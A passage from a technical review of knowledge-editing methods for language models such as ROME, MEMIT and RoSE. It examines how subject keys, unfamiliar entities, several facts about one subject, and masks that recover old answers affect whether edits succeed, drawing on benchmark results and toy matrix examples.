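ROME can still edit such a name, since it takes its layer from an average over many other facts. In fact, the location of a fact seems to matter little even when the model does know it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly, traced each one, and edited it with ROME at nine different layers. They scored each edit by how much of the possible gain in the new object's probability it achieved:

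$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(o^* \mid s,r) - p_{\text{before}}(o^* \mid s,r)}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(o^* \mid s,r)}$$

Tracing placed many of these facts outside the range of layers that MEMIT edits in GPT-J, but ROME still changed them. ROME's average score was 99% at its usual layer and above 96% at every tested layer but the last. At the usual layer, edits worked slightly less well on facts that tracing had located there, with a correlation of −0.13, and at most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

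Part of this may be a ceiling effect. When almost every edit succeeds, tracing has little variation to explain, and the choice of layer probably explains a large share largely because edits failed more often at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they measured paraphrase accuracy and specificity, and when they tested GPT-2 XL and the zsRE dataset. Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Is Editable*, also moved MEMIT's block of five layers to different depths and found that its success rate on CounterFact hardly changed. He and colleagues found that depth can still affect how well an edit carries over to rewordings, but this effect comes from the layer itself and does not depend on where a particular fact is stored.

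Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model has gathered at others. If so, ROME does not have to find the old fact and replace it where it is stored, and should still work when there is no old fact. Their evidence for that last point is indirect, since GPT-J already knew all 652 facts in their experiments.

They also tried other objectives, including one for erasure, which lowers the probability of the true object without naming a replacement. Unlike ROME's usual objective, this one has to include the true object. Across all the objectives and four editing methods, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation in success. This held even for erasure, where one might expect the location of a fact to matter more than it does for installing a new answer.

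### Marking the subject in the prompt

Users of ROME or MEMIT have to mark which words of the prompt name the subject, because the program takes the key from the last of those words. Deng and colleagues tested how much this matters by taking the key from the last token of the whole question instead. The results are percentage accuracies on KEBench, another editing benchmark.

| Editor and position of the key | Original question | Reworded question |
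|---|---|---|
| ROME, end of the subject | 77.9 | 68.4 |
| ROME, end of the question | 44.1 | 23.6 |
| MEMIT, end of the subject | 74.8 | 64.3 |
| MEMIT, end of the question | 37.6 | 27.1 |

Both methods clearly depend on the subject's position, but that is different from depending on what the model knows about the subject, since "Glibberthorn plant" is as easy to mark as "Space Needle". The drop could have at least two causes. First, a key taken from the end of the question also reflects the relation and the wording, so a reworded question produces a different key. Second, tracing shows the middle MLP layers playing a large role at the end of the subject, so a value written at the end of the question may be in the wrong place. Deng and colleagues compared positions but did not compare familiar subjects with unfamiliar ones.

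### A key that is stable and distinct

Every name produces a key, but an edit also needs different mentions of the subject to produce nearly the same key, so that the model retrieves the new value for all of them. Other subjects should produce different keys, or the edit will change their facts too. Both requirements depend on $k^T C^{-1} k_*$, which *Keys to Robust Edits* calls whitened similarity. The higher it is for a key $k$, the more the edit changes the layer's output for that key.

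The researchers measured this similarity in Llama 2 for 100 CounterFact facts. They rephrased the subject, shuffled its tokens, or added 512 tokens of unrelated text. On a scale where the original key scores 1, rephrased and shuffled subjects generally scored below 0.4, and some were no closer to the original key than random keys were. With added text, scores ranged from 0.2 to 0.9.

An edit can fail when the prompt gives the subject's name in a different form. If ROME edits a model to place Slovenia in Antarctica, the model may still place the "Republic of Slovenia" in Europe. In a test on 400 facts, ROME succeeded every time on the original prompt, 89.8% of the time with added text, 61.0% with a rephrased subject and 13.0% with a shuffled one. MEMIT did somewhat better on rephrased subjects (73.3%) and shuffled ones (30.0%). A shuffled name is a harsh test because it may no longer name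 anything, but a model should treat "Republic of Slovenia" and "Slovenia" as the same country.

To test whether the keys caused the failures, the researchers trained a small module to move the keys of rephrased and shuffled names towards the edited one. ROME's success on rephrased subjects rose from 61.0% to 88.0% for phrasings used in training and from 62.6% to 75.5% for new ones, while specificity fell by only 1.5 points. The new value was evidently usable, and many failures occurred because the rephrased name did not retrieve it.

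The researchers also searched about 80 million tokens of text for unrelated passages whose keys resembled those of CounterFact subjects. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a passage ending in "Kobe", and the closest for the BMW Z3 ended in "Toyota Celica". Editing a fact about Jordan could therefore affect the model's output about Kobe Bryant, even though the model knows both players well.

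Text before the prompt can also weaken an edit. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025), edits succeeded 90.9% of the time with nothing before the prompt, and between 72.7% and 90.0% when words related to the fact came first. The lowest figure was for rare words associated with the old object. Such words may make the model more likely to give its old answer, in which case adding a fact where the model has no old answer would avoid this problem.

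An extreme mismatch between the averaged key and the plain one caused ROME's collapses, which occurred when the subject came first in the prompt. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* reports that in GPT-2 XL the denominator of the update averaged 0.04 in collapse cases and 9.60 in normal ones.

Using the averaged key throughout prevented the collapses, but most of these edits had no effect on the plain prompt. Efficacy on the problem cases was 5.2% in GPT-2 XL and 30.6% in GPT-J. Putting random text before the test prompts raised efficacy to 100% in both models, because the edit had stored the value under a key that the model produced only when something came before the name. Even then, paraphrase accuracy stayed low, at 17% and 33%.

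Averaging the key over prefixes does help with ordinary subjects. When Gupta and colleagues repaired ROME's code, they also tried a version that used only the plain prompt's key. In GPT-2 XL, that version had a paraphrase accuracy of 88.7%, compared with 95.8% for the averaged key.

These experiments establish that a subject can be familiar to the model and still have a poor key. None of them compares familiar names with invented ones, so whether unknown names have worse keys remains open.

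### An unknown name in the toy memory

The two-number memory from the previous section shows what a poor key does to other facts. It has $W = [5, 3]$ and the stored keys $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so $C$ is the identity matrix. Now suppose that an unknown name produces the key $(0.8, 0.6)$. Nobody has stored anything under it, but the memory still returns

$$0.8 \times 5 + 0.6 \times 3 = 5.8$$

*Keys to Robust Edits* proves more generally that if the stored keys span the whole space, any new key returns a weighted sum of the stored values. An "empty" slot in the matrix therefore holds a blend of other subjects' values, which later layers may turn into a plausible guess or into no particular answer.

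To make the memory return 8 for the new name, ROME needs to add 2.2. The key has length 1, so the denominator is 1 and

$$\hat{W} = [5, 3] + 2.2 \times [0.8, 0.6] = [6.76, 4.32]$$

The new key now returns 8, as intended, even though there was no old fact to replace. But the edit also damaged both existing facts, changing the first stored answer from 5 to 6.76 and the second from 3 to 4.32.

It is tempting to blame the damage on the name being unknown, but a known subject with the same key would cause exactly as much. Suppose the memory had also stored the pair $(0.8, 0.6) \to 5.8$. The matrix $[5, 3]$ already fits this pair, so $W$ stays the same, while $C$ gains the term $k_*k_*^T$. For any invertible $C$,

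$$(C + k_*k_*^T)^{-1}k_* = \frac{C^{-1}k_*}{1 + k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

The extra term only divides $C^{-1}k_*$ by a number. Since $C^{-1}k_*$ appears once in the numerator of ROME's update and once in the denominator, that number cancels, and the result is again $[6.76, 4.32]$. For a given $W$, ROME therefore makes the same change whether or not the subject's own key was among the stored ones. But a real model that had learned about the subject would also have different weights.

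An unknown name with a distinct key would cause no damage. For example, if the memory had a third number that no stored key used, $W$ could be $[5, 3, 0]$ and the name's key $(0,0,1)$. Writing 8 for that key would give $[5, 3, 8]$ and leave both stored answers unchanged. ($C$ would need a small positive number in the third direction to have an inverse.) Real models have far more keys than dimensions, so such an unused direction is unlikely.

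With $C_0$ equal to the identity matrix, MEMIT changes the matrix to $[5.88, 3.66]$. This moves the stored answers half as far as ROME did, but the new name returns only 6.9, short of the new value. In this respect, an unknown subject is easier for MEMIT to edit than a known one. If $C_0$ had also included the name's own key, the old pair would have limited the change, and the answer would have reached only about 6.5.

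AlphaEdit can protect one stored answer, but this can change the other more than ROME does. If it preserves the key $(0,1)$ and the limit on the size of the update is negligible, it has to add 2.75 to the first number to raise the new name's answer by 2.2. This gives $[7.75, 3]$, with the protected answer still at 3.

Edits may also spread in a way that does not require similar keys. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, point out that hidden states vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. They measure the effect of an edit along direction $k$ by

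$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

where $c_k$ is the change that the edit causes in that direction and $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$ is the usual size of the signal there, over $n$ samples. When $\sigma_k$ is tiny, even a small edit can exceed the normal signal. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single edit often did so in many directions. The calculation does not depend on whether the model knew the subject. It also does not establish that the fragile directions carry any facts, and Ren and colleagues explicitly avoid assuming that they do.

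### Finding a value for a subject the model does not know

Although the search for the value doesn't use the old object, an old fact can still affect how large an edit has to be. *Keys to Robust Edits* derives a lower limit on the change in the value, for a simplified model in which the edited layer reaches the output through one attention layer:

$$\|(w_{o^*} - w_{o^c})^T W_V\| \cdot \|v_* - v_o\| > \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$$

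Here $w_{o^*}$ and $w_{o^c}$ are the output vectors for the new and old objects, $W_V$ is a matrix in the attention layer, and $v_o$ is the value before the edit. $\epsilon_1$ is how much higher the old object's score is than the new one's before the edit, and $\epsilon_2$ is how much higher the new object's score should be than the old one's afterwards. The model converts these scores into probabilities.

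A firmly held fact has a large $\epsilon_1$ and so needs a larger change. If the model is guessing, $\epsilon_1$ is likely to be small. Other things being equal, the bound therefore implies that adding a fact is easier than replacing one, which is the opposite of what the word "overwrite" suggests. This fits Rosati and colleagues' finding that insertions did slightly better than true modifications, although other differences between the two groups could explain that result.

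In the search, the term that preserves the continuations of "Space Needle is a" does assume that the model knows something worth keeping. If the model doesn't know the name, this term preserves whatever the model guesses from it. For "Glibberthorn plant", the guess is probably harmless, since the name contains the word "plant". An invented person is more of a problem. For example, the form of the name Kye Ji-Su can lead a model to predict South Korean citizenship, and the term would preserve that guess as if it were knowledge. If the new fact contradicts the guess, the two terms of the objective conflict. This follows from the equation, but researchers have not yet measured how much it matters.

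An edit by Meng and colleagues may illustrate the problem. They changed what Frank Jakobsen plays to "pastoral", which in this record is a kind of music. GPT-2 XL then wrote about his novels and pastoral landscapes, and GPT-J described him grazing livestock in meadows. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of "pastoral". But if the models had known Jakobsen as a musician, the description of him that the edit preserved should have favoured the musical sense.

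The model also needs to know something about the new object. In examples from *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?*, models edited with ROME generated reasonable text when they already knew either the subject or the object, but failed when they knew neither.

### Whether later layers use the value

A value at the end of the subject's name has no effect until later attention layers carry it to the end of the prompt. *Do I Know This Entity?* gives reason to think this transfer works less well for unknown names.

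The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, they looked for directions that were active at the last token of familiar names but not of unfamiliar ones, or the reverse. They found both kinds, and the same directions worked for basketball players, films, cities and songs. For example, the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" activates a "known" direction, and the invented title "Turquoise Submarine" activates an "unknown" one. The clearest directions were in the middle layers. The "unknown" directions were also more active for 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

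These directions affect what the model does next. Certain attention heads (units within an attention layer) extract facts from the subject's last token, and they attend to this token less when the name is unfamiliar. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the "unknown" direction to a familiar name reduced attention to the name, while adding the "known" direction increased it. In the chat version of the model, the "unknown" direction made it refuse nearly every question about unfamiliar subjects, and the "known" direction could make it invent details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent basketball player.

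ROME writes its value at the token that these heads attend to only weakly when a name is unfamiliar. The edit may still succeed, because the search for the value runs through the whole model, including the later heads. It can therefore compensate for weak attention with a stronger value, or it might find a value that switches off the "unknown" signal. But a stronger value usually means a larger $v_* - Wk_*$, and the change to every other subject's output grows in proportion to that difference. Editing an unknown name could thus cause more damage than editing a familiar one with an equally good key.

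This is a conjecture, because the experiments used unedited models and nobody appears to have published a test of these signals in an edited model. Researchers could write (Glibberthorn plant, grows in, Peru) into a model and check whether the "unknown" direction is still active at the plant's name. If it is, a chat model might complete "The Glibberthorn plant grows in" with "Peru" but refuse to answer when asked where the plant grows.

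## What happens when the subject is new to the model?

*Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?* argues that ROME is less suited to newly arisen entities because it relies on finding and editing information the model already has about a subject. When the researchers tested ROME on subjects that were new to the edited model, it did better than this argument suggests.

### Storms, television series and invented people

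The researchers wrote 170 questions about 85 subjects, a set they called Entity Inferences. The subjects are television series and natural disasters from 2020 and 2021, and made-up people, such as a film director named Leighanna Smith. Each subject comes with a one-sentence definition, which the editor writes into the model. The model then fills a gap in a new sentence by choosing from 6 to 12 options.

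Some definitions contain the answer to the question that follows. For example, a model learns that Cyclone Niran struck northeastern Australia and then has to choose where the cyclone left widespread damage. Other questions require a small inference. After learning that *Dracula* is a horror series, the model should complete "Dracula makes me feel" with "scared".

GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, so it can't have stored facts about any of these subjects. The table gives its accuracy in percent. The right-hand column is for questions about other, similar subjects, where an edit should leave accuracy unchanged.

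| Method | Edited subject | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 32.9 | 32.9 |
| ROME | 54.3 | 29.9 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 46.5 | 35.4 |
| Fine-tuning all layers | 62.9 | 24.1 |
| Definition in the prompt | 64.1 | 32.9 |
| Another subject's definition in the prompt | 26.5 | 32.9 |

ROME achieved about two thirds of the gain from putting the definition in the prompt. Fine-tuning the whole model was more accurate but did more damage to other subjects. GPT-2 XL had no facts about a hurricane that formed in 2020, so ROME's gain suggests that it can write an object where the model doesn't already have one.

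The result is weaker evidence about whether ROME needs a usable representation of the subject, because the researchers marked only one word of each name as the subject. For Hurricane Nana they marked "Hurricane", and for the South Korean drama *Tale of the Nine Tailed* they marked "Tale". The vector at "Hurricane" can't depend on "Nana", which comes after it, so the edit that taught the model about damage in Belize used a key that any hurricane's name would produce. Some of ROME's successes probably came from editing a familiar word. The paper gives no separate ROME score for the invented people.

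### A harder test and a problem of format

The researchers also used Entity Cloze By Date (ECBD), a set of sentences from Wikipedia articles about entities that arose between January 2020 and September 2021. The model again receives a definition, but it must now predict a missing phrase without answer options. The score is perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts the phrase. A perplexity of 40 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens.

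GPT-2 XL had a perplexity of 42.8 before editing. Putting the definition in the prompt lowered it to 26.6, while fine-tuning on the definition lowered it only to 39.4. ROME raised it above 100. On an easier subset, where the definition contains the missing phrase, fine-tuning lowered perplexity from 31.0 to 16.8, but ROME again raised it above 100.

The researchers left ROME's scores out of their main table because they considered ECBD out of scope for it. ROME takes a subject, a prompt and an object, and encyclopedia definitions often don't divide into those parts. For the definition of the 2020 UEFA Super Cup, they made "UEFA" the subject and "was the" the object. That edit contains almost nothing about the match, and a new value that makes "was the" more likely after "UEFA" could easily damage other predictions. Edits didn't run when the subject was next to certain characters, such as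 an opening bracket.

The format could therefore also explain why ROME failed on ECBD, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the subjects being new. Fine-tuning doesn't use that format, and its small gain suggests that the questions were hard for any method that changes weights.

### Steve Jobs and Lawrence Palmer

Three further edits in the same paper do keep the format fixed. Each completes the statement that a person is an American business executive who runs a certain company. The researchers varied whether the person and the company were new to GPT-2 XL, then had the model generate text about what the person is famous for.

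When they edited the model to make Steve Jobs the head of State Powers, an unfamiliar company, its output said that he had invented the electric car and had innovative ideas about energy. They judged this reasonable, given the company's name. When they made the unknown Lawrence Palmer the head of Apple, the output said that he had designed the Macintosh. When they made Palmer the head of State Powers, the output described him as part of a television series called *The Palmer Family*.

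So ROME failed only when both names were unfamiliar. The researchers suggest that the right parameters may then be harder for ROME to locate, but ROME edits the same layer for every fact.

A simpler explanation is that the model had no information about State Powers. The paper doesn't report whether the edited model still named State Powers when given the original prompt. If it did, the new fact was present, but the model couldn't use it to infer what Palmer might be famous for.

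These three illustrations use one passage each, so they can't establish a rule, but the Apple case shows that an unknown subject doesn't always prevent a useful edit.

### Teaching a definition by distillation

Some of the same researchers then tried to put a whole definition into the weights. Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues (2023), in *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation*, used context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if a text were in its prompt.

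A language model first writes five continuations of the definition. For the chatbot ChatGPT, these might be sentences about answering questions or writing text. One copy of the model, the teacher, then processes each continuation with the definition in front of it, while another copy, the student, processes the continuation alone. Training adjusts the student's weights so that its predictions match the teacher's. For a definition $d$ and a continuation $c$ in which the entity's name ends at token $\ell$, it minimises

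$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|c|-\ell}\sum_{j=\ell+1}^{|c|} D_{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}[\,\cdot \mid d, c_{<j}]\;\big\|\;P_{\text{student}}[\,\cdot \mid c_{<j}]\big)$$

Here $c_{<j}$ is the part of the continuation before token $j$. Only tokens after the name count, because until the name appears, the student's input doesn't show which entity the sentence is about. If the definition doesn't help to predict a token, the teacher's and student's predictions for it already match, so training on it changes little.

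The test used 1,000 ECBD sentences about 153 entities from 2022. One entity is PitchCom, a wireless system that baseball players use to request pitches. A test sentence about PitchCom describes an extension tube that brings something closer to the player's ear, and the model has to predict "sound". No single triple about PitchCom contains that answer.

With GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters), distillation lowered perplexity from 31.0 to 25.3 when the larger GPT-3.5 wrote the continuations, and to 26.0 when GPT-Neo wrote its own. Fine-tuning on the definition lowered it to 28.5, and placing the definition in the prompt lowered it to 21.9. Most of the gain from distillation came from the definition itself, since perplexity still fell to 26.7 when Padmanabhan and colleagues trained on continuations that belonged to other entities, with the right name added at the front.

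They tested MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, with edits in a better format than ROME's in the earlier study. Each edit used the entity's full name as the subject and the rest of the definition, from a chosen point onwards, as the object. A single MEMIT edit lowered perplexity slightly, so the new subject didn't make the edit useless. But perplexity rose when MEMIT edited more than 25 entities at once. Distillation handled up to 150 entities and outperformed MEMIT.

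Twenty-five is a surprisingly low limit for a method that could write 10,000 CounterFact triples into GPT-J. The model was smaller than GPT-J and the objects were much longer than CounterFact's, so the newness of the subjects is only one possible cause. Repeating the MEMIT edits on familiar entities would have helped to separate these causes. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested distillation on well-known entities such as SpaceX and Eminem, where it lowered GPT-Neo's perplexity from 37.0 to 34.5, but they report no MEMIT score for that set.

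On CounterFact, ROME was clearly better at installing the new object. The table gives percentages for 150 edits to GPT-2 XL.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase accuracy | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 19.3 | 23.7 | 53.7 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 95.3 | 13.8 |
| Distillation | 79.3 | 68.0 | 22.8 |

Specificity is low throughout because Padmanabhan and colleagues tested it more strictly, by stating the edited fact just before asking about a neighbouring subject. ROME is good at making the model produce one object after a given subject and relation, while distillation is better at teaching it what a definition implies. A new entity usually comes with a definition, while a CounterFact subject comes with a single triple, so anyone comparing the two can easily mistake a difference in format for a difference in what the model knows.

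### Recent facts and rare facts

Other benchmarks contain recent or rare facts, but these need not be about subjects the model doesn't know. KnowEdit sorts its tests by operation and uses 1,266 recent Wikidata facts to test insertion, but a recent fact, such as Messi's transfer, can concern a well-known subject. For modification, it uses other material, including 885 counterfactual changes to Wikidata facts. A difference in scores between these sets could arise because their relations or subjects differ, or because the counterfactual objects are false, so it would not isolate the effect of having no old fact.

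Editors can also fail when they change existing facts. Ren and colleagues tested ROME and MEMIT on counterfactual Wikidata edits, and both scored zero. A low score on a new subject therefore can't be attributed to missing knowledge without a comparison with familiar subjects under the same conditions.

Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, made a similar comparison for rare facts. They took triples from SNOMED CT, a large database of clinical terms, and counted how many documents in the medical library PubMed mention both the subject and the object of each triple. Rare facts had fewer than 10 such documents, and common ones had at least 1,000. The test set contained 22,952 rare triples, 210 common ones, and two groups of intermediate frequency.

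| Editor | Efficacy, rare | Efficacy, common | Paraphrase accuracy, rare | Paraphrase accuracy, common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0 | 98.7 | 68.4 | 72.5 |
| MEMIT | 86.2 | 89.9 | 47.4 | 50.0 |
| MEND | 91.3 | 91.0 | 46.8 | 49.9 |
| IKE | 83.9 | 85.9 | 43.7 | 48.8 |

ROME wrote rare facts almost as reliably as common ones and had the best efficacy and paraphrase accuracy of the four methods. Its paraphrase accuracy was about four points lower on rare facts than on common ones. IKE's was about five points lower, even though IKE doesn't change any weights, so the decline is unlikely to result from ROME having to edit stored information.

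ROME edits also narrowed the accuracy gap that training had left between rare and common facts. Before editing, BioMedLM, a model trained on biomedical text, had a relative accuracy 22.9% lower on rare facts than on common ones. After editing, it was 16.2% lower.

Yi and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to relations that allow several objects. For example, hypertension is associated with heart disease, stroke and kidney disease. Such relations make up 90.4% of the rare group, and a model gets no credit for giving a correct object other than the target. Within the rare group, BioMedLM's accuracy after ROME edits was still 16.4% higher on facts with one possible object than on facts with several.

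The study supports the view that ROME can add facts a model barely holds. It provides less evidence about unknown subjects, because the count covers the subject and object together. An obscure treatment for a common disease counts as a rare fact, even though the model may represent the disease well.

### One key for all the facts

A new entity also needs more than one fact, whereas a familiar subject often needs only one correction. To discuss the Glibberthorn plant, a model would have to learn where the plant grows, what it looks like and which family it belongs to. This matters because all facts about a subject share nearly the same key, and a matrix returns only one value for a given key.

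The two-number memory from earlier makes the problem visible. Suppose the matrix returns 5 for the key $(1,0)$, and one batch of MEMIT edits requests both 8 and 14 for that key. If the old pair has negligible weight, the least-squares solution returns

$$5 + \frac{(8-5)+(14-5)}{2} = 11$$

which is neither of the requested values. ROME applies its edits one after another, so the memory would return 8 after the first and 14 after the second. In a real model, the second value might happen to preserve some of the first fact, but ROME's search for it includes no requirement to do so.

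Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, measured the effect with 100 Wikidata triples, each with a different relation. They made two versions with the same relations and objects. In one, every triple was about "John Smith", and in the other, each had a different person's name. MEMIT's success rate dropped sharply once a batch held two facts about John Smith, and was below 50% with ten. The table gives efficacy in percent when all 100 facts were in one batch.

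| Model | MEMIT, 100 names | MEMIT, one name | MEMIT-Merge, one name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100 | 30 | 55 |
| GPT-J | 100 | 27 | 51 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99 | 38 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99 | 31 | 67 |

The version with 100 names is also evidence about insertion, though Dong and colleagues designed it as a control. They attached one person's facts to another person, so many of the edits probably had no old object to replace. For example, one edit makes the physicist Dennis Sciama the doctoral advisor of the French writer Paul Morand, and a model is unlikely to have stored an earlier advisor for him. MEMIT still had an efficacy of at least 99% in every model, and a paraphrase accuracy of 77% to 91%. Dong and colleagues didn't check what the models answered before the edits, so the number of true insertions is unknown.

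They also tested whether the shared key caused the problem. In "John Smith's father is", nothing comes before the name, so every fact about him has exactly the same key. In "The name of the father of John Smith is", the relation comes first and changes the key slightly. Edits in the second form succeeded more often, although the subject was still John Smith. Ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't assign one value to each key, had similar efficacy with one name and with many, though its scores were often low in both cases.

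Familiar subjects have the same problem. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) built the S²RKE benchmark, with 4,503 subjects and an average of 4.9 facts about each, because CounterFact has only 1.1 per subject. On GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2, they compared edits about one subject with the same number of edits about different subjects. ROME, MEMIT and the related method PMET all did worse when the edits shared a subject.

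Duan and colleagues then found that the first edit in a sequence survived less well if the last edit concerned the same subject, which suggests that later edits damage earlier ones. In a further test with MEMIT on GPT-J, two facts about one subject had almost identical keys, and the edit for the first fact was much less likely to succeed than when the two facts had different subjects.

A new entity is more exposed to the conflict because it needs several facts at once, not because the model doesn't know it. An editor can often update a familiar subject with a single change.

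### Finding one value for several facts

A single value can in principle support several facts, because later layers can draw on different parts of the same vector. MEMIT goes wrong by finding a separate value for each fact and then fitting a compromise between them. MEMIT-Merge, which Dong and colleagues propose as a remedy, groups the facts by subject and searches for one value that makes all the objects likely together:

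$$v = \arg\min_v \sum_j -\log P_v[o_j \mid (s, r_j)]$$

MEMIT-Merge's success rate stayed above 90% at batch sizes where MEMIT's was around 50%. But with 100 facts about John Smith, MEMIT-Merge reached only 51% to 71%, and its paraphrase accuracy was 32% to 44%. One value evidently can't store an unlimited number of facts, at least when this search has to find it.

Merged values are also fragile. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, found that models could often repeat such facts in the sentence form used for the edit, but failed when the same facts came up in a question or an instruction. They explain this with two measurements on 200 samples in Qwen2.5 7B.

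The tolerance radius $R$ is the amount of random noise that the value can absorb before the model's answers become unreliable. It averaged 92.9 when an edit had to support one fact and 23.3 when it had to support several. The several facts pull the value in nearly unrelated directions during the search, and few vectors satisfy them all. The deviation $D$ is how far a rewording shifts the effect of the edit:

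$$D = \|\Delta W(\tilde{k} - k)\|$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the change to the matrix, $k$ is the key from the original sentence, and $\tilde{k}$ is the key from the reworded one. With MEMIT's usual formula, $D$ averaged 26.1, slightly more than the merged value could tolerate. The comparison is rough, since rewording doesn't shift a value in a random direction, but it explains why rewording would break a merged edit but not an edit of a single fact.

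The matrix $C$, which is meant to protect other subjects, contributes to the problem. Its inverse magnifies differences between keys in directions that ordinary keys seldom use, including some of the small differences that rewording causes. When Liu and colleagues replaced $C$ with the identity matrix, $D$ fell to 17.4. They argue that this is safe because the keys of different subjects are almost unrelated, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.04, where 1 means identical directions. But some pairs of keys can be similar even when the average is low, and *Keys to Robust Edits* found such a resemblance between the keys for Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant.

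Their own editor, RoSE, makes this replacement and also searches for the value over several phrasings of each fact. The percentages below are for instruction-style questions from S²RKE.

| Editor | Efficacy, Qwen2.5 7B | Paraphrase accuracy, Qwen2.5 7B | Efficacy, Llama 3.1 8B | Paraphrase accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 26.0 | 38.7 | 22.4 | 41.2 |
| MEMIT | 50.5 | 44.7 | 35.9 | 44.4 |
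| AlphaEdit | 63.8 | 49.6 | 34.3 | 44.1 |
| MEMIT-Merge | 75.5 | 52.8 | 75.1 | 58.5 |
| RoSE | 86.7 | 63.8 | 87.3 | 66.9 |

Every editor kept specificity within about one point of the unedited model's, so RoSE's gains didn't visibly worsen results for other subjects on this test.

Liu and colleagues also ran a test closer to teaching a model about someone new. LoCoMo-Edit uses facts about the characters in long conversations, whose personal details a model is unlikely to have learned in training. Its questions sometimes combine several facts or depend on dates. The score measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, with a maximum of 100. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score rose from 9.4 without editing to 10.4 with MEMIT, 14.4 with MEMIT-Merge and 24.5 with RoSE. In Qwen2.5 7B, it rose from 11.3 without editing to 21.9 with RoSE, but fell to 8.8 with AlphaEdit.

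RoSE also has to edit all the facts about a subject together, which Liu and colleagues say makes it unsuitable when information arrives over time. If a company was founded last year and appoints a new director next month, the editor needs the company's earlier facts again to compute a value that supports both them and the new one, so somebody has to keep a record of those facts outside the model.

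## Does a successful edit replace the old fact or only hide it?

In the two-number memory, ROME changes $[5, 3]$ to $[8, 3]$. This edit overwrites the old fact, because the new numbers hold no trace of the 5. But a language model can store a fact in many more places. ROME changes one matrix in one of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, and its search for a new value does not include forgetting the old object as a goal. A model that now answers "Paris" could therefore still hold "Seattle" in weights that the edit did not change.

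### Bringing the old answers back

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested this by trying to recover old answers from edited models. They looked for a mask, a small set of positions in the edited matrix where setting the weights to zero would undo many different edits. If every edit replaced its own fact in its own way, a mask fitted to some edits should do little to undo others.

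They fitted one mask to 3,000 ROME edits from CounterFact. Each edit had its own edited matrix, but the mask had to remove the same positions from all of them. They trained the mask to make the old object more probable than the new one while removing few weights and keeping the model's predictions close to the unedited model's. They then applied the mask to 1,700 edits about other facts. For MEMIT, they fitted a mask to a batch of 1,000 edits, tested it on 1,000 others, and masked only the last edited layer.

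The table gives percentages for the unseen edits.

| Editor and model | Weights removed from the layer | Old object more probable than the new | Same top answer as the unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 82 | 77 |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0 | 79 | 72 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 68 | 66 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 74 | 78 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8 | 78 | 65 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9 | 70 | 60 |

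Without the mask, the edited models gave the old object the higher probability in at most 7.2% of cases, and usually in fewer than 1%. Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts rather than erase them.

The results on unseen edits largely answer the objection that the mask favours old objects simply because it was trained to. The mask has no information about the subjects of these edits, so it can't supply the old objects itself. Nor could it succeed just by making certain words more likely. In CounterFact, "French" can be the old object in one record and the new object in another, so a general bias towards "French" would help with the first and hurt with the second.

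The main test used the same ten relations as training, so the mask might have learned something specific to them. On 1,000 ROME edits from ten other relations, the mask still restored the preference for the old object in 77% of cases for GPT-2 XL, but only 59% for Llama 3.2. At least in Llama, part of the effect seems to depend on the relation.

Apparently, not just any damage to the edited layer would have the same result. When the researchers instead removed whole rows or columns of the matrix, they had to delete nearly the entire layer to reverse 90% of the edits.

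The 82% for GPT-2 XL does not measure the share of old facts that survived. Meng and colleagues found that unedited GPT-2 XL already gave the false object the higher probability in 22.2% of CounterFact records, so full recovery would mean preferring the true object in about 78%. The mask slightly exceeds this, perhaps because the samples differ or because its training favoured old objects more than the original model did. Even the unedited model gave the old objects in this study an average probability of only 4.5%.

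On a harder test, GPT-2 XL's top answer matched the unedited model's 77% of the time after ROME and the mask, compared with 1% after ROME alone. But the unedited model's top answer was not necessarily the old object. The experiment therefore shows that a model's earlier behaviour mostly survives an edit, and this behaviour includes the old fact only where the unedited model could produce it.

This also doesn't show where the old answer is still stored. It might come from other layers, which ROME doesn't edit, or from the weights that remain in the masked matrix. Either way, the edit can replace what one matrix returns for "Space Needle" and still leave Seattle elsewhere in the model.

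### The role of attention

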